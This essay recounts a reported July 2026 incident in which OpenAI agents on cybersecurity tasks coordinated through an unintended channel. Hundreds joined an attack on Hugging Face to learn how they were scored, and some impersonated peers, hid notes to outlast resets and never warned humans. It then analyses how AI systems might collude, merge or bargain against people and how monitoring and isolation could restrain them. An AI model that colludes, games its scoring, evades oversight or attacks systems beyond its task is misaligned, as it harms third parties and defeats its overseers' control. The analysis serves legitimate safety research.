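On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a target program through one particular weakness. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents came to work together. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

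OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but the agents all got their software through the same internal server, where they could notice signs of one another's activity. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

Late on 8 July, an agent with one of the impossible tasks left a message on the server asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly because they hoped to find out how the test was scored.

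METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and that about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Agents therefore did not need identical weights to join in.

The agents' similarity seems to have helped them understand one another. The first message was a string of abbreviations with almost no context, yet others soon replied. METR saw this often and suggests that the agents could fill in the gaps because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

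Similarity was less useful for agreeing on a place to meet. When one agent founded the main message board, it didn't know that another agent had started a different board about five hours earlier. The two had the same idea but chose different places, so the rest needed to see messages before they could gather in one. The same thing happened with private mailboxes, which became useful when the list of public messages grew too long. The first agent to create a mailbox never received a message in it. Another agent apparently reinvented the idea five hours later, and the practice spread as others saw it in use.

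### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder but a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and wrote in its own reasoning (the text a model produces to work through a problem before acting) that the newcomer could take over the research. The newcomer became one of the main organisers. It handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work from this organiser, directly or through other agents.

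But no single agent was in charge. The Hugging Face attack grew out of discoveries that other agents posted, and different coordinators took the lead. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join, and many then specialised in one part of the work.

They also developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could own a file, ask the others to hold off on changing it, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. A teammate had a replacement but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. It looked at how the group had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and put the replacement in place when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

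Other cases went worse. One agent invited vetoes of a risky plan but waited only about 40 seconds before going ahead. Another asked everyone to wait, but somebody overwrote its files anyway. The main organiser complained of duplicated effort, and agents raised false alarms more than once.

METR concluded that the group reached some milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached. But by 13 July the group had not achieved its main aim, a general way to obtain a passing score, and METR found it hard to judge how much of the coordination had helped. The group was also not compared with a single agent that had the same total computing power.

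The board also gave the agents a memory that their operator could not remove by restarting them. Environment resets during the test returned some agents to an earlier state and erased what they had learned since. Their messages stayed on the board, however, and agents began to store notes there to recover after a reset. An operator who restores a checkpoint to repeat a negotiation will therefore have to clear every place where the AI could have left itself a note.

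### Signatures and promises

Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Agents responded by signing important messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published public keys, which others could use to check that later messages came from the same author. Together, these agents sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

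A signature prevents others from impersonating an agent, but it doesn't make the agent keep its commitments. The agents had no deposits or trusted hardware to enforce them, so they relied on reminders, appeals to fairness and pressure from the group.

The hardest promises to keep were to run experiments that could ruin an agent's own chance of passing the test but would give the other agents information. Organisers appointed recruiters to find agents with little computing time left. One agent agreed to take part and later tried to delay for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and could save hundreds of others. The first agent weighed its wish to keep going against fairness and the value to the group, and decided to go ahead. METR could not confirm that it did. In other cases, agents did crash or end their own runs in such experiments.

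These sacrifices resemble what members of a team would do, but most of the volunteers that METR describes believed they had already spoiled their own chances of passing, so even a selfish agent would have lost almost nothing by volunteering. A team member that cared only about the total number of passes would volunteer even if it was sure to pass. If information from one experiment raises the chances of 300 agents by one percentage point each, it adds three passes on average, while the agent that runs the experiment can lose at most one. Yet one agent that expected to pass, and had invented one type of experiment, cancelled its own version minutes before finishing because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

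The agents' stated reasons are also mixed. METR had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. Ninety-seven were seeking information about the scoring or access to it, 89 were seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. METR didn't have time to check these labels closely. It found that agents freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and it noticed no agent that relied on the others' work without contributing.

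### Who joined and who refused

About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack. Of 533 agents already active on the board when it began, more than 90% soon took part, so no more than about 50 of them stayed out. Most of the other agents that didn't join had probably stopped running before the attack or started after it, rather than declined to take part.

The board reached only a small part of the population. If OpenAI was running 20,000 agents, the 1,200 it reached were 6% of them. Most of the rest presumably never found the board, and agents with solvable tasks had less reason to look for help. The participation rate therefore measures how agents behaved once they had joined the group, not how a randomly chosen copy would have behaved.

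Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task, but few acted on this. METR describes one that refused outright because it considered the activity malicious. Another refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but continued with other parts of the attack. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data. Another agent vetoed the idea as an attempt to manipulate a person, and the third agent accepted the veto. Others talked themselves out of their doubts, in one case with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

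No agent tried to warn a human. METR's search found between three and six that considered it. Their reasons for not doing it included that it wasn't their task and that they saw no easy way to report anything. If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1% chance of warning somebody, the chance that none would is less than one in 1,000. So either each agent's chance was much smaller than 1%, or the agents' decisions depended on one another. Both are likely among copies that read the same messages.

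### What training contributed

Nobody told the agents to build a message board or organise themselves, but OpenAI had prepared them for it by training the research model for persistence and for collaboration between agents. OpenAI means its agents to stay isolated in most settings, but during some of their training it lets a model delegate work to other agents and exchange messages with them.

The habit then spread to settings where those features were switched off. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed an unavailable file left a note asking any other agent to upload it. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and write their own. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share,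 had increased sharply. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour.

This weakens the inference that any large group of capable copies would organise itself the same way. A developer that trained its models differently might see much less of this behaviour. But it may not be limited to OpenAI, since METR notes reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents.

METR also relied heavily on an AI model to read the evidence about the incident, because there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two under investigation. It made errors that METR didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, METR thought it had played down a plainly deceptive act, and a second reviewing agent defended the act partly because it had been approved on the message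 board. METR found no sign that the model was deliberately protecting other agents but could not rule this out. It also warned that the summaries may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, although METR says that nothing removed was important to its conclusions unless the text notes otherwise.

### A shared task without a shared goal

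The agents on the board behaved more like a hastily formed organisation than a single player. Some impersonated other agents or overwrote their files, which a single decision-maker with access to all the messages would not have done to itself. Still, a thousand agents divided up work, settled some disputes and changed direction together within a few days, without any binding commitments. Knowing that the agents sometimes quarrelled would have been little help to a target such as Hugging Face.

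But cooperation was unusually easy in one respect, because each agent wanted to pass its own test and one agent's pass took nothing away from another's. A general method would have helped them all, so they had a common interest even if none of them cared about the others. If OpenAI had announced that only the first ten agents to finish could pass, each agent would have had a reason to keep its useful discoveries secret, and the same copies might have treated one another as rivals. The agents also did not have to agree on anything beyond the test, such as how to divide money or power, where a gain for some would have been a loss for others.

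## Would AI systems with different goals form a bloc that leaves humans out?

AI systems that wanted different things would have to agree on how to divide money or power before they could act together against people. Some safety proposals count on them failing to agree. For example, one AI checks another's work and reports any plot it finds because it has nothing to gain from the other's success, but the two might agree to cooperate instead.

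### Yudkowsky's argument

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity. He expects them to cooperate with one another but not with people, partly because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

The next item on the list applies this to AI systems that check each other. One AI designs molecular machines, and another has to approve the designs. The designer's secret goal is to fill the universe with staples, and the checker's is to fill it with paperclips. The designer commits to give half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through, so it doesn't need to know the checker's goal. The checker verifies the commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, and approves a dangerous design. In a simpler version, the designer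 hides the code for a new superintelligence inside the design, and the checker can see that this new system would divide the universe between them.

Both examples are about superintelligences, and Yudkowsky notes that verifying the commitment "excludes human-level intelligences". Verification greatly affects how much the promise is worth to the checker. Suppose the checker values its promised half at 100, the plot has a 10% chance of success, and a failed plot leaves the checker no worse off. If the checker is certain that the designer will keep its word, approving the design is worth 10. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance of that, approving is worth 1. If an operator offered a reward worth 2 for reporting the plot, the checker would gain more by reporting if the promise was unverified, but more by approving if it was verified.

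The incentive to make a deal doesn't depend on intelligence, because human-level systems could also prefer half of something to nothing. But they have less reason to leave people out, because their operators can test and replay them, and can probably understand them about as well as the systems understand one another. People do have one disadvantage, since they have no code to show as proof of their intentions. Even systems that could read each other's code perfectly might settle on a wasteful agreement, because the commitment folk theorem allows both good and bad outcomes.

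### Merging into one successor

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested that AI systems could avoid most of the trouble of keeping promises to each other. Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to an online mailing list, compares them to two companies that could gain by working together. Companies that trade have to haggle, enforce contracts, and accept that hidden information will prevent some good deals. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the new company has to keep its managers and staff working for the owners instead of for themselves.

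Two AI systems could avoid this last problem by building a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they own and know. They would need to check the new system only once, during its construction. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what program an existing AI is running, and concluded that any society of AI systems might merge voluntarily into a singleton.

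Systems that couldn't merge might instead each adopt the average of their goals, perhaps with a trusted third party checking that they had. Dai pointed out that this process might stop when only two groups remained, because no third party would be left.

The owners of a successor wouldn't have to hand over everything at once. If two owners each have 100 processors and take turns transferring one at a time, their contributions never differ by more than one processor. This is harder with something that can't be divided, such as a secret or the password to a weapon.

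### Why one agent can carry out an efficient bargain

A mathematical result supports the idea of merging. Each plan the successor might follow gives the original systems, A and B, a pair of expected payoffs, which can be plotted as a point with A's payoff on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. The successor can also choose randomly between two plans, and by varying the odds it can reach any point on the line segment between theirs. The set of possible points is therefore convex, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

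If a bargain is Pareto efficient, its point lies on the upper right edge of the set, because otherwise some plan would be better for one system without being worse for the other. Since the set is convex, a straight line can touch it at that point and leave the rest of the set on one side. The slope of the line gives a weight, w, between 0 and 1, for which no plan has a higher value of

w × (A's payoff) + (1 − w) × (B's payoff).

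*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves this. For example, suppose the successor can give A and B payoffs of 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 7 and 7. If w, the weight on A's payoff, is 1/2, the successor chooses 7 each, because the weighted total is 7 rather than 5. If w is above 0.7, it chooses 10 for A and 0 for B.

A single agent with a single goal can therefore carry out any efficient bargain between A and B. But A and B still have to choose which bargain by agreeing on w, and they may make incompatible demands about w, just as they could about the division itself.

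Sometimes the weights aren't enough. In the earlier fight-or-relinquish game, one player could have a prize worth 10 if the other gave it up. Equal weights make every lottery for that prize equally good, so the builders would also have to specify the odds.

### When the parties expect different things

The payoffs in this argument are expected payoffs, so they depend on what each party believes. If A and B agree about what each plan is likely to lead to, w never has to change. Harsanyi proved this, and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) generalises his theorem to parties that disagree.

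*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses the example of dividing a cake to show what goes wrong with fixed weights. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide the cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake, worth 30, to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both therefore prefer the second plan, which is in effect a bet on the cake's color.

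A robot that looked at the cake and then maximised a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities couldn't carry out this bet. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake is worth 30r, giving it to Bob is worth 30(1 − r), and halving it is worth 20. The robot will give Alice the whole cake only if r is at least 2/3, and Bob the whole cake only if r is at most 1/3, so no value of r allows both.

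One agent can still serve both owners if the weight it gives each owner changes as it learns. Critch proved that an efficient agent must judge each owner's interests by that owner's own beliefs, and multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what the agent has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights end up in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then has a weighted value of 27, compared with 20 for halving it and 3 for giving it all to Bob. Dai had suggested averaging the owners' beliefs and goals separately, which with equal weights would have meant halving the cake and giving up the gain from the bet.

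Parties with different beliefs can therefore still merge, but not under a fixed compromise, and their merger is harder to maintain. After three observations like this one, weights that started equal would be 729 to 1, and the losing party would badly want to undo the deal.

People who joined such a merger could lose influence this way even if they began as equals. Suppose they give each of ten events a 50% chance, while their AI partner gives each an 80% chance. If eight of the ten happen, the people's weight falls from 50% to about 13%. They would have accepted this risk at the start because they trusted their own forecasts.

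### Could human-level systems merge?

To merge, AI systems would have to build a successor that reliably pursued an agreed goal. Human developers can't yet do this, because testing a trained network doesn't establish what goal it has learned. AI systems of human ability would start with the same problem, and they might not be able to describe their own goals precisely enough to average them. A large, fast population might solve the problem sooner than people would, but until it did, every member would risk merging into a successor that didn't pursue the agreed goal.

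In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai considers what would follow if AI systems could merge easily. Hanson had compared people living among far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. He suggested that people could be safe if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people's property. Dai objected that merged systems would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. But AI systems with different goals that cannot yet merge may need contracts and courts as much as people do, so Hanson's hope is more reasonable for a human-level population.

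Dai also argued that a corrigible AI, one that lets people shut it down or change it, could not merge with one that doesn't, because the merged system would have to either accept human control or reject it. Dai saw this as a competitive disadvantage for safe systems, but it also means that systems that stayed corrigible would be hard to recruit into a bloc against people.

### Alliances without code reading

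On a simpler argument, AI systems could form a bloc without merging or having a special way to verify promises. Oligarchs who fear one another still exploit the same population, and rival colonial powers have sometimes cooperated against the peoples they ruled. On this account, the powerful can cooperate against the weak because they communicate more often and more easily with one another than with the weak.

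An online essay illustrates the point with a tribal leader who tries to play two industrial nations against each other. The nations hate each other more than they care about the tribe, but they meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe. Each uses the leader's offer as leverage in its other disputes with its rival. The rival learns of the offer and makes a better one, and the two nations eventually join forces against the tribe.

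AI systems could have a similar advantage. Two AI systems that message each other once a minute would exchange 1,440 messages for every reply from a person who writes once a day. If the person offered one of them a reward for exposing the other, the two systems would have plenty of time to agree on a better deal with each other.

Critics of the essay replied that colonial powers often fought one another and that local peoples allied with different sides, with varying results. This seems historically accurate, but it isn't very reassuring, since few of those peoples ended up better off for having been colonised.

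A more practical objection is that operators may be able to prevent AI systems from having a private channel. The essay's argument depends on the AI systems communicating more freely than people can. But an operator can run an AI as a service that handles one request and then forgets it, and the AI need not know who sent the request or whether anyone is watching. The agents in the July 2026 incident did find a channel their operator hadn't intended, so preventing this will take some effort.

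### Who would ally with whom?

Two AI systems that each want all the world's resources can still have reason to cooperate against humans. Suppose each values complete control at 1, and values losing to the other or being shut down by people at 0. A fair lottery for control is worth 1/2 to each, so both would rather join forces and draw lots than let people shut them down. This incentive disappears if their goals are exact opposites, as when one wants as many paperclips as possible and the other as few as possible. If each then values victory at 1, defeat at −1 and shutdown at 0, the lottery is worth 0, the same as shutdown, and neither gains from it.

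Most pairs of systems with different goals would therefore have some reason to cooperate, but either could also have a reason to cooperate with people. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, are each as powerful as humanity, and any two of the three parties can defeat the third and divide resources worth 1. If A and B plan to take half each, humanity can offer A 0.6 and keep 0.4. B can respond by offering humanity half. Whichever two parties agree, the third can offer one of them more.

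The outcome could depend on whom A trusts more. If A is sure that B would keep its promise but gives people only a 70% chance of keeping theirs, people have to offer A more than 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, to win it over. If A trusts people more than B, then B has to make the larger offer. So the argument for an AI bloc depends on AI systems trusting one another's promises more than ours, as well as on their shared opposition to human control.

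### Drexler's case for using many systems

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that people can readily prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems. In his proposal, several different systems would compete to propose answers, and others with different objectives would look for faults in them. Each instance would keep no memory of earlier problems and would get only the information it needed for its task. A single honest critic could expose a plot, so the plotters would need every critic to stay silent.

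If 20 critics each had an independent 90% chance of going along with a plot, the chance that all of them would do so is only 12%. If they were copies that always made the same choice, the chance would stay at 90%. Drexler's method therefore depends on real differences between the systems, but language models from different companies already tend to make the same mistakes.

Yudkowsky replied in an online discussion that if 20 minds much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, people would be foolish to count on them failing to cooperate. Drexler answered that rejecting a promising method required something like a theorem, not just a general point about smart minds. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof and accepted that some possible sets of superintelligences would betray one another.

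More importantly for human-level populations, Yudkowsky also accepted that people might keep relatively weak AI systems from cooperating. The remaining objection was that such systems might not be able to stop somebody else from building stronger ones six months later. Drexler thought they could, because systems with limited roles could still be excellent at engineering and planning, and could test defences by attacking them. People would have far greater resources than any attacker, and could use these systems to build up defences before the stronger ones arrived.

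Yudkowsky would rather have used a single AI that thought only about nanotechnology. Systems that watch one another for deception have to learn about minds and deception, which is the same knowledge they would need to deceive people.

Drexler's precautions also have a commercial drawback, because customers often want an AI that remembers previous work and cooperates with other systems. OpenAI trained the model behind most of the July incident to collaborate. The precautions look feasible for a developer who takes collusion seriously, but other developers may not adopt them.

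### Rivals with little time

Some writers think AI systems would be too dangerous to one another for an alliance to last. If each wants everything, each new AI is a threat to those that already exist. Even an AI's own next version may be a threat, if the update has changed its goals.

A plotting AI would then have to decide how long to wait. Suppose it has a 1% chance of defeating humanity today, and that chance doubles every year. If it wins, it has to fight the other AI systems, all equally strong. If the number of contenders grows by 50% a year, its overall chance of winning rises by a third each year until its victory over humanity is certain, after nearly seven years, so it should wait. If instead its chance against humanity grows by 50% a year and the number of contenders doubles, its overall chance falls by a quarter each year, so it should attack at once. People would then see many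 hopeless attacks, which would warn them but might also do serious harm.

An alliance could break down because each member fears that the other will strike first. In one illustration, two AI systems each have a 50% chance of eventually winning if both wait. If only one strikes, it has a 51% chance and the other has 10%. If both strike, each has a 20% chance. Striking is better whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. But betraying a partner who waits gains only one percentage point, and a small, reliable penalty would cancel that gain.

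The usual reply to the rivalry argument is that fighting wastes resources that the rivals could divide. An AI that wants red paperclips and one that wants blue paperclips could agree on a split that reflects their relative strength, such as 70% red and 30% blue. Human rivals often fight even when they could make similar compromises, partly because they misjudge each other's strength and can't rely on each other's promises. AI systems that could read each other's minds would largely avoid these problems. The rivalry argument is therefore strongest, and Yudkowsky's weakest, for AI systems at about human level.

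### What could weaker parties expect?

A bloc of AI systems might still leave people with something. Cats get food and medical care from people but have no say in whether they are neutered. The Amish in North America can negotiate lower medical fees because hospitals trust them not to sue. But both cats and the Amish depend on the continued goodwill of others with far more power.

People might also influence what the bloc wants. If many AI systems each had an imperfect version of human values and merged as equals, their independent mistakes would tend to cancel out. The compromise could then be closer to what people want than any single member's goals. But developers use similar methods and data, so the systems would probably share many mistakes, which merging would not remove.

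### Can people be a party to the bargain?

People could also bargain with AI systems directly. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks when such a bargain would fail if the AI systems had roughly human abilities and conflicting goals. He uses a standard model in which war destroys some of the resources the two sides are fighting over. If the resources are worth 1, war destroys 20% of them, and each side has an even chance of winning, then each expects 0.4 from war. Both should prefer any division that gives each side more than 0.4.

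The deal can fail if the sides disagree about who would win. If each believes it has a 70% chance, each expects 0.56 from war, and no split of a total of 1 can give both that much. Goldstein expects large disagreements because test scores don't show how an AI would do in a war, there are no earlier wars of this sort to learn from, and many people may refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent.

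Bargains can also fail when everyone agrees about the odds but the balance of power is changing. Suppose the disputed resources produce 1 unit a year for ten years, and a war would decide who gets them for all ten years. People have a 50% chance of winning today but will have only a 10% chance next year. If they fight now, their expected gain is 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 units.

Now suppose people make peace and the AI side gives them everything in the first year. From then on, the AI side could get an average of 0.72 a year by fighting, so it will leave people at most 0.28 a year. People can then expect at most 1 + 9 × 0.28 = 3.52 in total, so they would do better to attack now. If the AI side could commit to an equal split for all ten years, people would get 5 and there would be no reason to fight.

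An agreement about an off-switch or an AI's right to improve itself is especially difficult because it would itself change the balance of power. Goldstein therefore recommends limiting the growth of AI abilities and measuring them better.

Two sides at war can still agree to limit it, since both may want to. Human enemies have often done this by observing obvious boundaries, such as a river or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no civilians or territory for humans to spare in return, and their data centres may be inside human cities. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one limits it, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is then worthwhile for a side only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show restraint too.

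Goldstein argues that the same analysis applies to one superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker agents, or a union of different AI systems, because the structure of the conflict matters more than the structure of the agents. This is close to a claim of strategic equivalence, but some of his remedies work only against a population. People could give AI systems different architectures to make it harder for them to act together, or give them rights within existing states so that they identify with those states instead of with one another.

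### Rights and deals

Another of these remedies is to give AI systems property and contract rights, a proposal that Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein developed in a 2024 paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*. An AI that can't own anything is hard to pay, and one that can't go to court must trust whoever promised to pay it. These rights would let people and AI systems make many small exchanges, so each side would have something to lose by attacking the other. For example, if an AI gains 1 unit a month from trade and would gain 10 units from betrayal, another year of trade is worth more to it, at 12 units.

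This works only while the courts can enforce their judgments against both sides. An AI population that had become stronger than the state could keep its property and ignore its debts. Rights might also help AIs reach that point sooner, since an AI that can own property can buy more processors.

Narrower proposals don't require new laws. In 2025, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris discussed deals with AI systems that have goals of their own but are still too weak to take over. The AI would reveal its goals or do useful safety work, and people would pay it later with money or other resources. Suppose an AI values a takeover at 100 but has only a 2% chance of achieving one, so that trying is worth 2 to it. A payment worth 5 would be the better option if the AI thought it had more than a 40% chance of being paid.

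Reaching even 40% may be difficult. Developers routinely test AI systems in invented situations, so an AI may reasonably suspect that the offer is another test. A developer could reserve a particular phrase for real offers. It could also sign an ordinary contract with a human trustee, who would spend the money on the AI's behalf and have standing to sue if the developer didn't pay.

How much the developer must offer an AI to confess also depends on whom the AI would betray. If copies share a goal, one that confesses exposes them all, so it will want enough to make up for every copy's lost chance of success. If the members of a bloc have different goals, the developer can offer a reward to whichever confesses first, and each member then has to consider that another may already be talking to the developer.

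## Is a population easier to control than a single superintelligence?

A reward for whichever AI confesses first works best when the members of a bloc can't watch one another. Operators can isolate separate instances in this way, but a single mind has no members to separate. As the defender of Skalse's post pointed out under *How Smart Are Humans?*, people can also get useful work from instances without letting them interact. The defender added that developers could align each system before it met the others, choose their society's starting conditions, keep people involved for longer, and limit growth by rationing hardware. These differences in control would matter even if the population could do everything a superintelligence can.

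### Keeping instances apart

A company with 10,000 contracts to check can give each one to a separate instance, tell no instance about the others, and delete each instance's record when it finishes. This does little harm to the work, because no contract depends on another. Nobody could divide a superintelligence this way, because cutting the connections inside it would destroy the intelligence that made it useful.

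If the members of the population can't work together, the operator has to contain 10,000 systems of about human ability instead of one superintelligence. The number of systems still matters, because containment fails if even one escapes. If each instance has an independent one-in-a-million chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is about 1%. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance, it is about 63%. Separating the instances protects people against plans that need many participants, but not against a security flaw that any competent instance could find.

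Joint projects are harder to divide. If one instance designs an engine and another designs the wing that carries it, some information has to pass between them, and it is still a message even if a person delivers it. Instances may also find channels nobody intended them to have, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

Operators could let instances message each other and read what they send, but the instances' speed means this would take many reviewers. Suppose 100 instances run at 100 times human speed and each sends one message per hour of its own time. Together they send 240,000 messages a day. If a reviewer can read 400 a day, reading everything takes 600 reviewers. Six reviewers could read a random 1%, but they would have only a 39% chance of seeing any part of a plot that takes 50 messages. Even if they saw part of it, they might not recognise it. *Explaining and interrupting collective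 misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) points out that messages that are harmless one by one can together lead well-behaved agents to break a rule.

Separating the members of a population weakens it more when they need to tell one another more. In the game of left and right, stopping communication during play halved the team's chance of winning. But silence sometimes does no harm. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) compared AI agents that explored an environment together in silence with agents that could talk. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the silent agents' pictures of their surroundings scored 0.92, while the talking agents' scored between 0.51 and 0.63. The talking agents kept repeating nearly identical status updates and mentioned things that weren't there. When the researchers excluded those imaginary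 things, talking increased agreement somewhat, so agents that communicate better would presumably lose more from being separated.

### Testing instances before they meet

A developer can study one human-level instance at fairly low risk, because an AI that can't get past a company's security by itself can do only limited harm if a test goes wrong. If the test reveals a fault, the developer can retrain the model and test it again. Every copy of the model that passes then starts with its dispositions. A superintelligence might recognise the test and hide the fault, and a mistake might leave nobody able to try again.

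A test of one instance doesn't show how a group will behave, but developers can test groups too. Growing from one instance to a billion takes nine tenfold increases, and the developer can stop and examine the group after each. But at some size the group first becomes able to resist a shutdown, and every earlier test involved a weaker group. A group that planned to behave only until it was strong enough would pass all of those tests. A single AI that gradually became more intelligent would pose the same problem. The population is safer in this respect only if its members are too limited, or too badly coordinated, to keep hiding such a plan.

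The defender compared the influence of starting conditions to that of institutions and cultural norms, which shape a country for a long time. Operators could decide which models take part, what each may see, who can overrule whom, and what the first instances read. With saved checkpoints, they could start the same society many times and keep the arrangement that worked best. Anyone who thinks the collective will still end up like a single godlike mind must assume that these early choices lose their effect and that nobody restarts the society before they do.

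Some early evidence suggests that these choices matter, though not always as intended. *Human Values Matter* (2026) varies the mix of values in simulated communities of AI agents with limited resources. It reports that some values are critical to how the community fares, and cautions that findings about single models may not hold for groups. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports 1,584 simulations of groups in 16 languages. Safety instructions in the agents' prompts reduced visible problems in English, but increased them in Japanese for one of the three models. When the researchers tried to correct this with further instructions, the agents that received them became the largest source of problems. Training is a stronger tool than prompt instructions, so developers may get better results with it.

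### Waiting for people

People can stay involved in the work of human-level systems for longer because they can follow it. If a competent person could have thought of a plan, another competent person can probably check it. A superintelligence's plan might be too difficult for people to check, even if the superintelligence explained everything honestly.

Speed is again the main obstacle. Suppose an instance that runs at 100 times human speed needs approval after every eight hours of its own thinking, or 4.8 minutes of real time. If approval takes ten minutes, the instance spends about two-thirds of its time waiting, and a million such instances need about 680,000 reviewers at work around the clock. If the instance needs approval only once a month by its own time, it hardly waits and one reviewer can serve 44 instances, but the reviewer has only ten minutes to judge a month's work.

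The strongest argument that a population is as hard to oversee as a single superintelligence is that people may understand every step of its work and still not see where the steps lead. This argument is weaker if people have help. They could ask some instances to summarise and check the work of others, which is hardly possible when the only capable AI is the one under suspicion. However, checkers with the same weights as the workers would share their blind spots.

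### Rationing hardware

Limiting processors has a more predictable effect on a population than on a superintelligence. If operators cut the hardware behind a million human-level instances by 99%, either 10,000 instances remain or all million run at a hundredth of the speed. In both cases, no instance is smarter than a person. A superintelligence that kept running after the same cut might think 100 times more slowly, but it could still have ideas that no person would.

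A limit on computing power caps the number of copies only while the software stays the same. At Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second per copy, a cluster that performs 10²¹ operations per second can run ten million copies. If the copies learn to do the same thinking with a tenth of the computing power, the same cluster can run 100 million. Whoever sets the limit would have to restrict research into efficiency or keep lowering the limit. They would also have to know about every large stock of chips, including those held by rivals.

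### A collective of well-behaved copies

Control is hardest when people allow a population of billions of AIs to work together. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* (Matolcsi, 2025) argues that even this might not end in disaster. David Matolcsi, who works at the European AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity, offered a counterexample to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED), a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book contends that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die.

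Matolcsi starts by imagining billions of emulations of Matolcsi's own friends, who are clever, benevolent and good at working in large teams. Running at 100 times human speed, the emulations would probably soon surpass humanity in science, economic output and war, but they would probably not kill everyone.

Matolcsi next argues that methods like today's could probably produce AI systems about as capable and decent as these friends, at least for some years and under normal conditions. Matolcsi calls this the most contentious step. Developers would give the systems months-long tasks, catch failures and retrain the systems. This would not be very dangerous, because a single instance at human speed could no more take over the world than one of the friends could.

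Billions of fast copies of such an AI would then form a collective as powerful as the emulations. The book defines a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every sort of prediction and steering. Matolcsi thinks that a collective able to build interstellar spaceships and outwit every general would meet this definition, and that it would be quibbling to exclude it for having many parts. If the collective also stayed about as well behaved as its members, people would have built a superintelligence and survived.

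Matolcsi suggests several precautions to keep the population's values from drifting. No instance would run for more than 20 years of its own time. Most of the population would be less than a year old, so a recent copy of the original could watch each older one. The instances would agree not to compete in ways that lowered their standards. Each would also have slightly different filters and paraphrasers, so a text that corrupted one instance might not corrupt them all.

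At 100 times human speed, 20 subjective years last 73 days and one lasts less than four. If every instance runs for a year and some continue to 20, the age rule allows fewer than one in 19 to continue, because each of those spends 19 years in the older group. The others' experience is lost unless they write it down. Matolcsi accepts that the precautions would have serious drawbacks, but thinks billions of able workers would still be very powerful.

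In the comments, Matolcsi agreed that relying on the plan would be deeply irresponsible, and said only that it was not over 90% likely to fail. If developers have a one-in-three chance of making the individual instances well behaved, and the collective then has a one-in-three chance of staying that way, the plan has an 11% chance of success. That is enough to refute a claim of more than 90% confidence in doom, but far too low for the plan to be considered safe.

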